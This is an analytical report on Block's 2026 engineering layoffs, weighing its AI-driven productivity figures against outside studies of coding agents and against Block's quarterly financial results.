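The August figures appear to be the latest. A detailed Taiwanese report on Block's third-quarter letter, 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), covers bitcoin, lending and profits but has no newer count of code changes.

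### How deep a cut the figures support

The 40% rise reported in February supports a cut of about 29%, since 71 engineers could then do the work of 100.

The April figure supports a much deeper cut. Suppose Block kept 60% of its engineers, roughly the share of all employees it kept. If each made 2.5 times as many changes as in January, together they would make 1.5 times as many as the full department did then. The 60% is only an illustration, and rough estimates of Block's engineering losses are closer to half. The table shows how much the total depends on the share of engineers kept.

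| Share of engineers cut | Rise per engineer needed to keep total output the same | Total output if each makes 2.5 times as many changes |
|---|---|---|
| 29% | 40% | 1.8 times January's |
| 40% | 67% | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 100% | 1.25 times |
| 60% | 150% | the same |
| 70% | 233% | 0.75 times |

The last row matches the engineering cut of about 70% reported in the employee's post. If that unconfirmed figure were right, Block would be making a quarter fewer changes than in January, even with each engineer making 2.5 times as many. The total would have risen if the cut were below 60%.

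Block's June figures for Builderbot imply about 10,000 production code changes a week, of which Builderbot merged about 1,500. If half the engineers had left and the rest were making 2.5 times as many changes each as in January, the January total was about 8,000 a week. If Builderbot did almost nothing in January, it accounts for three-quarters of the increase. The remaining engineers would then have made about 8,500 changes a week with their other AI tools, slightly more than the whole department made in January, and changes per engineer would still have more than doubled.

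Block decided on the cut before it had the April figure. It had the 40% figure and was betting that the number would keep rising, which it has so far.

### How an average can rise when people leave

Output per engineer also depends on who the engineers are. In a hypothetical department of 100 engineers, 60 make 10 changes a week each and 40 make 4 each, for a total of 760 and an average of 7.6. If the company lays off the 40, the average rises 32%, to 10, although nobody works faster and the total falls 21%.

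Something like this probably happened at Block. Managers would tend to keep people they considered productive, and Block had been reviewing its staff's performance earlier that month. Some engineers with low counts may still have been valuable, such as a senior engineer who spends the week reviewing other people's designs and changes little code herself. Dorsey's plan to replace managers with player-coaches who write code would also raise the average if Block counts engineering managers as engineers.

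But the departures can't explain the whole rise if Block counted changes the same way in both months and fewer than 60% of its engineers left. If 40% left and those people had made no changes, losing them would lift the average to 1.67 times its old level. To reach 2.5 times, those who stayed would still have to make 50% more changes than they did in January. If half left, the rest would have to make 25% more. These are minimums, since the people who left must have made some changes.

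The 40% figure reported in February is smaller but less affected by this problem, because it came before the mass layoff. Block could do much to settle the matter by publishing January and April counts for engineers who worked there in both months.

### What a count of changes leaves out

A production code change has no standard size. The engineer in the invented café example could have split her one pull request into three, for the till, the receipt and refunds. Splitting is often good practice because small changes are easier to review and undo, and it takes almost no effort when an agent writes the separate descriptions and tests. A team that split every change this way would triple its count without building anything more.

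The count could also understate the increase. Many of the reviewers whom Newman and colleagues surveyed said that pull requests now more often contained too many changes. If that is also true at Block, each change counted there may contain more work than before. Without figures on the size of Block's changes, nobody can tell which effect is larger.

Mistakes can also raise the count. If Block counts the release of the faulty tip code, its withdrawal and the corrected version as separate production changes, the tip option adds three to the total instead of the one it would have added had the code worked the first time.

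The bigger problem is that a count of changes doesn't measure their value. A corrected spelling counts as much as a new way to underwrite loans. Dorsey said on the August call that AI was making it easier to build all the software Block needs, and that "what's harder is knowing what to build". The count measures the part he called easier. When changes take less effort, teams make some that weren't worth an engineer's time before, as Anthropic's staff did with small repairs and internal tools. Those changes are useful, but they are probably worth less on average than the ones the team would have made anyway, so 1.5 times as many changes is likely to mean less than 1.5 times as much value.

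Block's per-engineer figure presumably includes the changes that Builderbot makes almost by itself. Builderbot isn't an engineer, so those changes raise the average. In April it made 15% of production changes. Without them, output per engineer would be about 2.1 times January's level instead of 2.5, or a little more if Builderbot was already making some changes in January. If Block divides by the number of engineers only, a bug fix that a product manager requests from the agent in Slack would also raise the average.

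Including this work in the average makes sense for deciding how many engineers to employ, because Block doesn't need an engineer to write a change that Builderbot can make. But it makes the average a worse measure of how fast engineers work. Suppose automated tools make 100 routine changes a week at a company with 100 engineers, which adds one change per engineer to the average. If the company dismisses half its engineers and the tools still make 100 changes a week, those changes add two per engineer.

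Engineers can also change how they work when their pull requests are counted. Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied doubled their merged pull requests after their technology chief asked them to. Some of that was surely extra work, but the easiest way to meet the target is to split the same work into smaller pull requests. Block's engineers had reason to look productive this spring, after thousands of their colleagues had just left. If managers judge performance by these counts, the counts become less reliable as evidence of anything else.

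The figure also excludes what Block spends to get the output. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) reports that product development spending in the third quarter fell only 11% from a year earlier, so output per dollar has probably risen much less than output per engineer.

### Whether customers get more

Square's 130 features are better evidence than code changes, because a feature is something a seller can use. Dorsey complained in 2025 that AI wasn't bringing customers new features any faster, so the 130 features are an improvement by his own standard.

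The comparison implies that Square shipped no more than about 43 features in the first half of 2025. But Block decides what counts as a feature, and it could use a looser definition in a year when it wants to show that it ships quickly. In late 2025, according to its fourth-quarter letter, Block presented "over 150 upgrades" to Cash App from the past year. These upgrades may be smaller than features, or Block may use the two words interchangeably.

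A raw count of code changes is also a poor measure of what customers notice. Square's 130 features work out at five a week, while the whole company was making about 10,000 production code changes a week in June. Many of those changes must have been to other products, and one feature can take dozens of them, but most are probably repairs, adjustments and internal work that no seller would recognise as new.

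Block has also launched larger products since the cut. The *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) lists Cash App Tags (chips that let people pay by tapping an everyday object), a $40-a-month phone plan, and a way to send and receive stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to the dollar. Engineers can't inflate this kind of output by splitting up pull requests. Buzz followed in July, and Dorsey said a very small team had built it.

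These launches don't show how much the smaller company can build from scratch, because some of the work began when Block had 10,000 people. Block was already testing Moneybot, an AI assistant in Cash App, in late 2025 and made it generally available this year. Afterpay Pre-Purchase, which lets people choose to pay in instalments before they buy, entered a pilot in February and reached everyone in the second quarter. Dorsey credited Buzz's speed to two years of earlier work. If the cut has hurt Block's ability to start new products, the effect may not appear until Block has released all the products it was already working on in February.

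AI's effect is also hard to separate from that of Block's other changes. At Block's *Investor Day* (2025), three months before the layoffs, Dorsey said that "all of our velocity" over the previous six months to a year was due to its investment in AI infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with his doubts earlier that year. In the same talk, he said Block had also ended a structure that "pitted" Square and Cash App against each other, put engineering back at the centre of the company, replaced leaders and narrowed its focus. Any of these changes could help a company ship more features, with or without agents. They could also make the first half of 2025 an unusually easy period to beat, if the new structure was still settling in.

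The jump in code changes between January and April is harder to attribute to the old reorganisation, which had been in place for well over a year. Better models, wider use of agents and the layoffs are more likely causes, and all three came within about four months.

### Faults after a change

Block reported in its May letter that its incident rate in the first quarter of 2026 was over 70% lower than a year earlier and over 40% lower than in the last quarter of 2025. The rate matters because more output would be worth little to a payments company if it came with more outages.

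Together the two figures imply that most of the improvement came during 2025. If the rate was 100 in the first quarter of 2025, it was about 30 a year later. That was 40% lower than in the last quarter of 2025, when the rate must have been about 50. Block had therefore halved the rate before the layoffs, and mostly before the models improved in December. In its letter, Block credits both its AI investments and a "broader focus on reliability", and the timing suggests that the focus on reliability accounts for a good share of the improvement. Automated review may also have helped, but Anthropic's AI reviewer would have caught only a third of past bugs, a much smaller reduction than Block's.

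The first-quarter figures also mainly describe the larger company, because Block announced the cut on 26 February, when nearly two-thirds of the quarter had passed. For the period afterwards, Block says only that incident rates "have continued to improve compared to the beginning of the first quarter". Because that comparison starts in January, the statement would still be true if the rate had dropped sharply by late February and then risen a little once people left.

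The number of incidents can rise even when the rate per change falls, because it also depends on how many changes a company makes. Suppose, for illustration, that Block makes 10,000 changes a week and one in every 100 causes an incident, for a total of 100 incidents. If the rate falls by 40% and the number of changes rises by half, 15,000 changes cause 90 incidents, so sellers and customers would see only a small improvement. If the number of changes doubles instead, they cause 120 incidents. With a 40% lower rate, the total grows whenever the number of changes rises by more than 67%.

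The total number of incidents probably did fall over the full year. With 70% fewer incidents per change, Block would have needed more than 3.3 times as many changes in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier to have more incidents. That is unlikely, since it had fewer staff and much of the jump in output per engineer came near the end of the quarter or after it.

Splitting a change into several raises the count of changes and also lowers the incident rate, so the two figures don't independently confirm each other. If the engineer had released her tip option as three changes and only the one for the till had failed, the British tills would still have frozen, but the rate would have been one incident in three changes instead of one in one.

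The rate also covers only faults that follow a code change. Systems can fail when traffic surges, a supplier goes down or a security certificate expires, and a company that has lost many experienced engineers may take longer to recover. Block's figure does not distinguish a fault that delays a few receipts from one that stops every Square till for an afternoon. The number of minutes when sellers can't take payments would be a much better measure for them, especially since February, when some of the people who knew the old systems best left the company.

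## What outside studies find about speed and quality

Block's own figures can't separate the effect of AI from that of the layoffs. Outside researchers have tried to isolate AI's effect by estimating what programmers would have produced over the same period without the tools.

### Why a comparison group matters

In a randomised trial, chance decides which tasks programmers may use AI for. Researchers might, for example, toss a coin for each of 200 programming tasks. Because the assignment is random, hard tasks, skilled programmers and busy weeks should be split about equally between the two groups. If the tasks done with AI then take less time, the cause is either the AI or luck, and the researchers can calculate how big a difference luck could easily produce. They usually report the result with a 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the range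 includes zero, AI may have made no difference.

Companies rarely adopt software at random, so most large studies compare people who adopted a tool with similar people who did not. The two groups may still differ in ways that nobody recorded, but even an imperfect comparison can prevent a serious mistake. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they began working with agents. Their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers in repositories without agents, so the change is not good evidence that agents make reviewers careless. The clearest difference was that developers who worked with agents wrote much longer pull request descriptions.

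Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined experiments in which three companies gave an AI autocomplete tool to a random selection of their developers. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26% more tasks. Even with that many people, the true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 6% to 46%.

### METR's two trials

The first well-known trial of more capable tools had the opposite result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

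The developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

Those models are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about agents today. Inexperience with the tool may also have caused some of it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?* points out that the one participant who had already used Cursor for more than 50 hours was 38% faster with AI, though one person's result proves very little. The gap between felt and measured speed still matters because so much of the evidence about coding agents, at Block and elsewhere, is people's own estimates of how much faster they have become.

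METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer agents, including Claude Code and Codex. It included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results on 24 February, two days before Block announced its layoffs.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
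|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both ranges include zero, so the trial's results alone don't prove that AI helped. But METR thinks the raw results probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 by hand.

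Suppose AI would save a developer a lot of time on five of her ten tasks and none on the other five. If she submits only the tasks AI doesn't help with, the trial will show no time savings. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. One developer in the trial finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

The results understate the benefit by an unknown amount. METR notes that the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the improvement since early 2025. Time had also become harder to measure, because a developer who starts an agent and works on something else for an hour has to decide whether that hour counts toward the first task.

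Self-reported gains are much larger. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers. The typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the typical answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because, for example, a researcher who can build an interactive dashboard in an hour may save two days on a dashboard that may not have been worth two days of work.

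Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the gap in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two, and was confident both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

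### Merged changes at large companies

Studies of company records don't rely on people to judge their own speed, but the results can again be skewed by who chooses to use the tools. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago found that companies merged 39% more pull requests after they began using Cursor's agent, according to Plushcap, a site that summarises company blog posts. More experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code, perhaps because they were better at judging it. According to LeadDev, they were also more likely to ask the agent to explain code or plan a change before writing anything.

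The most useful comparison for Block comes from Microsoft. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied engineers there who began using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, a similar agent, in early January 2026. They measured how the adopters' daily output had risen and fallen over the previous 15 months with that of ten groups of engineers who never used either tool. They then used the non-users' output from January to April to predict how much the adopters would have merged without the tools.

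The adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. Repeating the calculation with a false starting date in October 2025 showed no effect, as a sound method should. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. Microsoft's engineers already had autocomplete, chat and an agent inside their code editors, so the 24% was in addition to any gain from those tools. Block's engineers already had similar tools in January.

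Heavy users seemed to gain more. Engineers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 15% more in weeks when they used one on three days. Some of this difference may arise because engineers with a lot of code to write that week have more reason to open a coding agent. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns GitHub. They disclose this, and they leave open whether the extra pull requests made the software better.

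Simpler comparisons give bigger numbers. Jellyfish's *What 800 Companies Tell Us About AI-assisted Engineering* reports that frequent Cursor users merged 3.46 pull requests a week, about twice the 1.65 merged by engineers in its baseline group. The two groups are different people, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of Cursor alone. Engineers who spend most of their week programming will both use Cursor more and merge more code than colleagues who spend it in design meetings.

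### From code to finished software

After a pull request is merged, more steps remain before anyone uses the product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain remains after each of these steps. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been about as active a year earlier. They looked back a year because many of today's apparent non-users may be using AI without leaving a public trace.

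The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, usually smaller than a pull request, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Claude Code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +981% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +199% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +146% |
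| Releases | +10% | +20% | +29% |

Agents that work unsupervised raised the totals further. With all three generations of tools combined, developers made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases.

People often adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which could make any tool look effective. To check whether this explained their results, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Developers who bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, showed no lasting increase in commits, and those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, showed a lasting increase of 23%. Both results were far below the increase for agents.

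The study also covered four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. None of this covers software that companies write for internal use, and the data on individual developers come from public projects, so the results may not apply fully to a payments company such as Block.

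Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the overall gain, explains much of why faster coding leads to a smaller increase in releases. For example, a team might need 100 hours to deliver a feature, including 40 to write the code. If agents make the writing three times as fast, it takes about 13 hours, but deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing still take 60. The total falls by 27% to about 73 hours, so the team can deliver about 36% more features in the same time.

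The other 60 hours may also grow. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Only part of the gain reached the companies' software output. In the example, an extra 10 hours of review and correction would raise the total to 83 hours and reduce the saving from 27% to 17%.

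Demirer and colleagues describe the same limit with an economic model. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI-written code and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, meaning that more code is a poor replacement for missing reviewers. At that value, unlimited code can multiply the next stage's output by at most (1 − θ)^(−1/3), where θ is the percentage by which that output rises when the amount of code rises by one percent. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code raises output by only 26%.

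That limit applies if people keep spending the same effort at each stage. A company can raise the limit by moving engineers from writing to reviewing, or by having software do more of the reviewing. The researchers told MIT Sloan that the human processes in their study had not changed, and they thought this explained the gap between coding gains and results.

### What happens to the code

Faster coding could also cause problems later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Commits rose 55% in the first month and 15% in the second, with no significant gain after that.

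The side effects lasted longer. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for likely faults without running it, rose 30% (plausible range about 18% to 44%). Code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose 42% (about 27% to 57%). Complicated code takes longer to change, so the added complexity could slow a project down later.

Projects with more code usually have more warnings and more complexity, whoever wrote it, so the raw numbers make Cursor's effect look worse than it is. Once the researchers accounted for the size of the codebase, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings and raised complexity by about 9%. The added complexity was probably not the main reason the early speed gain faded, because the researchers estimated that complexity would have had to increase about threefold to cancel it. They suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped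 using it. In projects where people kept adjusting its settings, the speed gain continued.

Half of these projects had three contributors or fewer, and they used early agents. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu used a similar method to study open-source projects that accept pull requests from agents. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also list this study among those in which a large early gain faded within a few months. They saw no such fading over four months at Microsoft with 2026 agents, but that may be too short a time for badly organised code to cause much trouble.

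*Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a controlled experiment with 151 professional developers that had more reassuring results about maintenance. Some developers wrote code with AI and some without, and different developers later extended that code without AI. The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not AI had helped write the original. But the experiment tested only one round of changes to an experimental program, so the results may not apply to years of work on a codebase like Block's.

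*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study, found that agents improved productivity but reduced people's understanding of the code. A programmer can merge a change without fully understanding it, but will have more trouble fixing it if it fails in the live service.

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) links instruction files for agents, like those Block's engineers wrote in 2025, with a smaller loss of quality after a project adopts agents. The files may account for only part of the difference, because careful teams are probably more likely to write them.

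### Why the results differ so much

Better models are one reason. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Its effect on their commits stabilized over the summer and autumn of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November. This is the best outside evidence for the turning point that Dorsey and Jennings place in December. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes a study, conducted with Sarkar, of 500 companies that used Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026. According to Demirer and colleagues, the study found that developers sent the agent 44% more messages a week after the late-2025 models came out, with the increase concentrated in more complex tasks.

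Familiarity with the code probably matters too. The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects well enough that they could often go straight to the right file, while an early agent had to search for it. Someone new to a codebase has more to gain from an agent that can explain it. At Microsoft, however, engineers with the shortest and longest service gained more than those in between, so knowing the company's code well did not stop people from benefiting.

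The size of the task affects the result because instructing an agent and checking its work take time even on small jobs. On a 20-minute repair, that can cancel out the time the agent saves. An agent could save much more time on a job that would take 20 hours by hand, but some developers in METR's trial kept such jobs out of it.

The same work can show a large gain or none, depending on the measure. If an engineer used to finish one task an hour and now runs two agents at once, each taking an hour per task, a trial that times each task will show no improvement, while her count of merged pull requests will double. The count is the better measure of her output in this case. But splitting one change into several pull requests raises the count without changing how long the whole task takes, and this could inflate the count at Block.

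Finally, an engineer's extra output can take up her colleagues' time. If she opens twice as many pull requests and two colleagues spend their afternoons reviewing them, her output rises more than the team's. This is one reason to expect studies that measure a company's finished software to find smaller gains than studies that count one person's code.

### How plausible Block's gain is

Block's figure, 2.5 times as many code changes per engineer as in January, is well above what Murphy-Hill and colleagues found at Microsoft. It matches the total effect on pull requests in the GitHub study, but that total compares developers using three generations of AI tools with developers using none, whereas most of Block's engineers already used AI in January. The GitHub average also gives more weight to a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two than to a professional who goes from 100 to 110.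 Agents working alongside developers raised commits by 109% overall, but by 62% among the most active quarter of developers.

Block's figure could still be right as a count of changes. The departures also raised the average, and the remaining engineers must have sped up by at least 25% to 50%, about the range at Microsoft between the average adopter and someone using an agent every working day. The real increase must have been larger, but Builderbot's nearly automatic changes account for part of it. Results also vary widely between companies. Ververs and colleagues cite an August 2026 McKinsey study in which 25% of organisations at least doubled their productivity and 30% became less productive.

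It is much harder to believe that each engineer now delivers 2.5 times as much finished software. In the 100-hour example, each feature would have to take 40 hours. With code-writing three times as fast, everything else would have to shrink from 60 hours to about 27. Block has tried to reduce that other work through automated review, smaller teams and fewer layers of management, so it may well do better than companies that only gave their staff new tools. The models have also improved since the Microsoft and GitHub data ended in the spring.

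The 30% rise in releases on GitHub would let a company keep up its output with about 23% fewer developers, and the 24% rise in pull requests at Microsoft would let it do so with about 19% fewer. Block seems to have laid off around half of its developers. To deliver as much as before, those who remain would have to double their finished output, and none of the studies that used a comparison group found a gain that large in anything beyond the code itself.

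## How Block has fared since the cut

In the nine months since the cut, Block has kept growing and has raised its 2026 forecast three times. The worst fear about the layoffs, that losing two-fifths of the staff would quickly damage the business, has not come true. These results are weaker evidence on whether AI replaced those people, because profits should rise under both sides' explanations, whether agents took over the work or Block had employed too many people since 2022.

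### Three quarters of results

Block reported in its May letter that gross profit grew 27% in the first quarter of 2026. Growth was 25% in the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Block shares slip despite second-quarter beat and raised 2026 guidance* (2026), and 22% in the third, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026).

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
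|---|---|---|---|
| Gross profit | $2.91 billion | $3.17 billion | $3.24 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | $728 million | $864 million | $923 million |
| Change from a year earlier | +56% | +57% | +92% |
| Restructuring, legal and other charges | $852 million | $365 million | $435 million |
| Net income | −$309 million | $89 million | $566 million |

Adjusted operating income is operating profit before costs that Block treats as exceptional, such as severance and legal settlements. Its 92% rise in the third quarter was so large partly because the same quarter of 2025 was weak. Net income, the standard measure of profit, was about $350 million in the first three quarters, down from $1.19 billion in the same months of 2025. Severance and legal costs explain much of that drop, and changes in the value of Block's own bitcoin also affect net income.

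In February Block forecast gross profit of $12.2 billion for 2026. In November it raised its forecast to $12.63 billion, 22% more than in 2025, and predicted a further 15% growth in 2027, according to Shaju and Srivastava's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026). The shares rose 15.3% the next day to $87.63, according to SmartArena's *Block: výsledky za 3. štvrťrok 2026* (2026). That was about 60% above their price just before the February layoff announcement.

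Block's gross profit growth has slowed each quarter since the cut, and its forecast for the fourth quarter implies only about 16%. Growth sped up all through 2025, so each quarter of 2026 has been measured against a stronger one. That is a simpler explanation for the slowdown than the loss of engineers. Compared with the same quarter two years before, gross profit was up just under 40% in the first quarter and between 42% and 44% in the next two, and the forecast implies much the same for the fourth.

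### Where the growth came from

The growth started well before the layoffs. Quarterly gross profit growth rose from 9% to 24% during 2025, as Dorsey noted in the February letter announcing the cut.

Most of Block's gross profit growth came from lending. New consumer loans, which include Cash App's Borrow and Afterpay's instalment plans, grew 32% year over year in early 2025 and 69% by the end of that year. Growth peaked at 82% in the quarter of the cut, then slowed to 59% and then 40%. In the first quarter of 2026, Financial Solutions, the category that includes Borrow, brought in $436 million more gross profit than a year earlier, which was 70% of the company's total increase.

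Block expanded lending largely by offering loans to more groups of Cash App customers and providing the money, including $2.8 billion in the year to March. Engineers had to build the software used to determine who can borrow, but they had finished much of that work before February.

Gross profit also leaves out Block's losses on loans and payments, which rose 65.6% in the third quarter, to $601.7 million. Subtracting them would lower third-quarter growth from 22% to about 15%. Ahuja told Reuters that customers were repaying Borrow loans well. Block predicted in May that losses would grow more slowly as the year went on, and so far they have.

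Square's results are a fairer test of how Block is doing with fewer staff, because Square depends less on lending and its sellers notice quickly when tills stop working. Its gross profit growth rose from 7% in the last quarter of 2025 to 9%, 13% and 14% in the first three quarters of 2026. A one-off tariff refund raised gross profit in the second quarter, but a one-off payment had raised it by about as much in the same quarter of 2025.

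That improvement counts in Block's favour, though AI may have contributed little to it. Block attributes a good deal of Square's growth to salespeople. In the first quarter it again enlarged its field sales team, in the United States and abroad, and signed up merchants through more than 140 outside sales organisations. Its sales and marketing spending rose 22%, excluding one-off costs. The February layoffs mostly spared outbound sales, among other areas. New features may have made Square easier to sell, but Block doesn't publish figures that would separate their effect from that of the sales effort.

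Block shows no sign of losing customers in large numbers. Cash App had 60 million monthly users in September, 4% more than a year earlier. The value of payments through Square in the United States grew 10% in the second quarter, the fastest rate in three years. A decline in the service would be slow to show up in these numbers, because a café unhappy with its tills may take months to change supplier.

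### What the cut cost and what it saved

The restructuring cost Block about $495 million, nearly all of it in the first quarter. Block expects to save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. At that rate, the savings should cover the restructuring cost in about seven months.

The saving works out to roughly $200,000 a year for each person who left. That is low for a group with so many engineers, and much less than the $340,000 implied by Om Malik's estimate of what a Block employee costs. Block's figure may exclude share awards, or it may already subtract some new spending.

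Even so, it gives a rough idea of how much the layoffs added to profit. Adjusted operating income in the third quarter was $443 million higher than a year earlier. The table splits that increase by cause, assuming Block received a quarter of the yearly saving in those three months.

| Cause | Effect on third-quarter adjusted operating income |
|---|---|
| Higher gross profit | about +$580 million |
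| Higher losses on loans and payments | about −$240 million |
| Saving from the February layoffs | +$200 million to +$225 million |
| Increase in all other costs | about −$100 million to −$120 million |
| Total | +$443 million |

The layoffs therefore account for about half of the increase. If Block had kept everyone and sold just as much, adjusted operating income would still have risen nearly 50%, to a little over $700 million. The sceptics were right that cutting payroll would raise profit whether or not AI worked. Dorsey can answer that gross profit held up without those 4,200 people, which nobody could have been sure of in February.

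Legal costs have been larger than the saving. Excluding restructuring, Block recorded about $1.16 billion of exceptional charges in the first three quarters, most of them legal. AiSeek's *Block agrees to $764 million settlement in DOJ money-laundering investigation* (2026) describes a proposed deal with the Justice Department over Block's controls against money laundering, and a separate $45 million settlement with 46 states over what Block told people about Cash App's safety. In November, Block agreed in principle to pay $442.5 million to shareholders who sued it, according to secwatch.observer's *Block agrees to pay $442.5M to settle federal securities class action* (2026). A court still has to approve that payment, and Block has warned that the Justice Department deal may not become final.

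Adjusted operating income leaves these costs out, so judging 2026 by that measure alone makes Block's year look better than it was. But none of the costs count against the decision to cut jobs. The shareholders' case, for example, covers people who bought shares between February 2020 and August 2024, before the layoffs.

### Why product development spending fell so little

Block spent $636 million on product development in the third quarter, 11% less than a year earlier, although it had probably lost around half its engineers. 商傳媒 saw the lower spending and higher gross profit as a sign that AI was filling the gap. The pattern is less clear over several quarters, based partly on figures that Google lists as research and development spending.

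| Quarter | Product development spending |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | $725 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $711 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $711 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1,039 million, or about $690 million without severance |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $609 million |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $636 million |

Spending was 16% lower than a year earlier in the first full quarter after the layoffs, then rose by more than 4% in the next quarter. It had already been falling before the layoffs. Excluding one-off costs, it was down 9% in the first quarter of 2026, even though most of the people laid off had worked for nearly two-thirds of that quarter. Block had been shrinking since 2024, so the February layoffs may not explain even the whole 11%.

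Product development spending fell by only $75 million, less than the smaller payroll should have saved. If product development accounts for 71% of the expected saving, as it did of the severance costs, its payroll should have fallen by $140 million to $160 million a quarter. That would mean its other costs rose by roughly $65 million to $85 million.

Software and computing costs are the most likely reason. Block wrote in May that higher software and cloud costs had offset part of the savings on staff, but it didn't give an amount. An engineer who uses several agents at once can run up a large bill for the models behind them. If the entire increase went on AI tools, that spending would be about $300 million a year, or $50,000 for each of Block's 6,000 remaining employees. The real figure is probably lower, because Block also had to pay more to keep people. It offered the data scientist Naoko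 Takeda a 75% pay rise, and a few hundred rises of that size would noticeably reduce the savings.

Share awards don't explain the small drop, at least in the first quarter. Block's quarterly filing shows that company-wide share-based pay rose from $315 million to $339 million, but $110 million of the new total came from the restructuring, compared with $11 million a year earlier. Without those amounts, share-based pay fell by about a quarter.

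Accounting rules could hide only a little of Block's saving from the layoffs. When engineers build software that a company will use for years, the company can record part of their pay as an asset and spread the cost over later years. Laying those engineers off then reduces current expenses by less than their full pay. Such costs normally appear under purchases of property and equipment, on which Block spent only $31 million in total in the first quarter, about the same as a year before.

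The extra spending on software and cloud services gives some support to Dorsey's explanation for the cut, because a company that had only got rid of surplus staff would have little reason to spend more on tools for the people who stayed. The tools are also a substantial cost. Block appears to have about half as many engineers as before, but it still spends nearly 90% as much on product development.

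The $27 million increase in spending between the second and third quarters could come from more use of AI, higher pay or new engineers. If Block is already having to replace the engineers it dismissed, it probably cut too many. But Block always planned to recruit some senior AI engineers, and spending figures don't show whether new engineers are those recruits or replacements. To tell them apart, readers would need Block to publish how many engineers it employs each quarter and what they work on.

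### The November cuts

Block reported strong third-quarter results on 3 November. The next day, as its shares jumped, it sent the notices to staff in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. In the message, which Business Insider saw, Block referred to "using better tools to handle routine tasks" so staff could concentrate on more complex work. Block declined to comment.

Dorsey warned in February that repeated rounds of layoffs would damage morale and the trust of customers and shareholders. Block could argue that the November cut was separate and smaller. It regards the February restructuring as finished in the second quarter, and most large companies close or shrink a team from time to time. Outsiders can't tell whether the November cut was routine without knowing how many people left. But employees who stayed in February because Block had promised to make all its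 cuts at once now have a reason to doubt that promise. That day's share price suggests that shareholders did not lose much trust.

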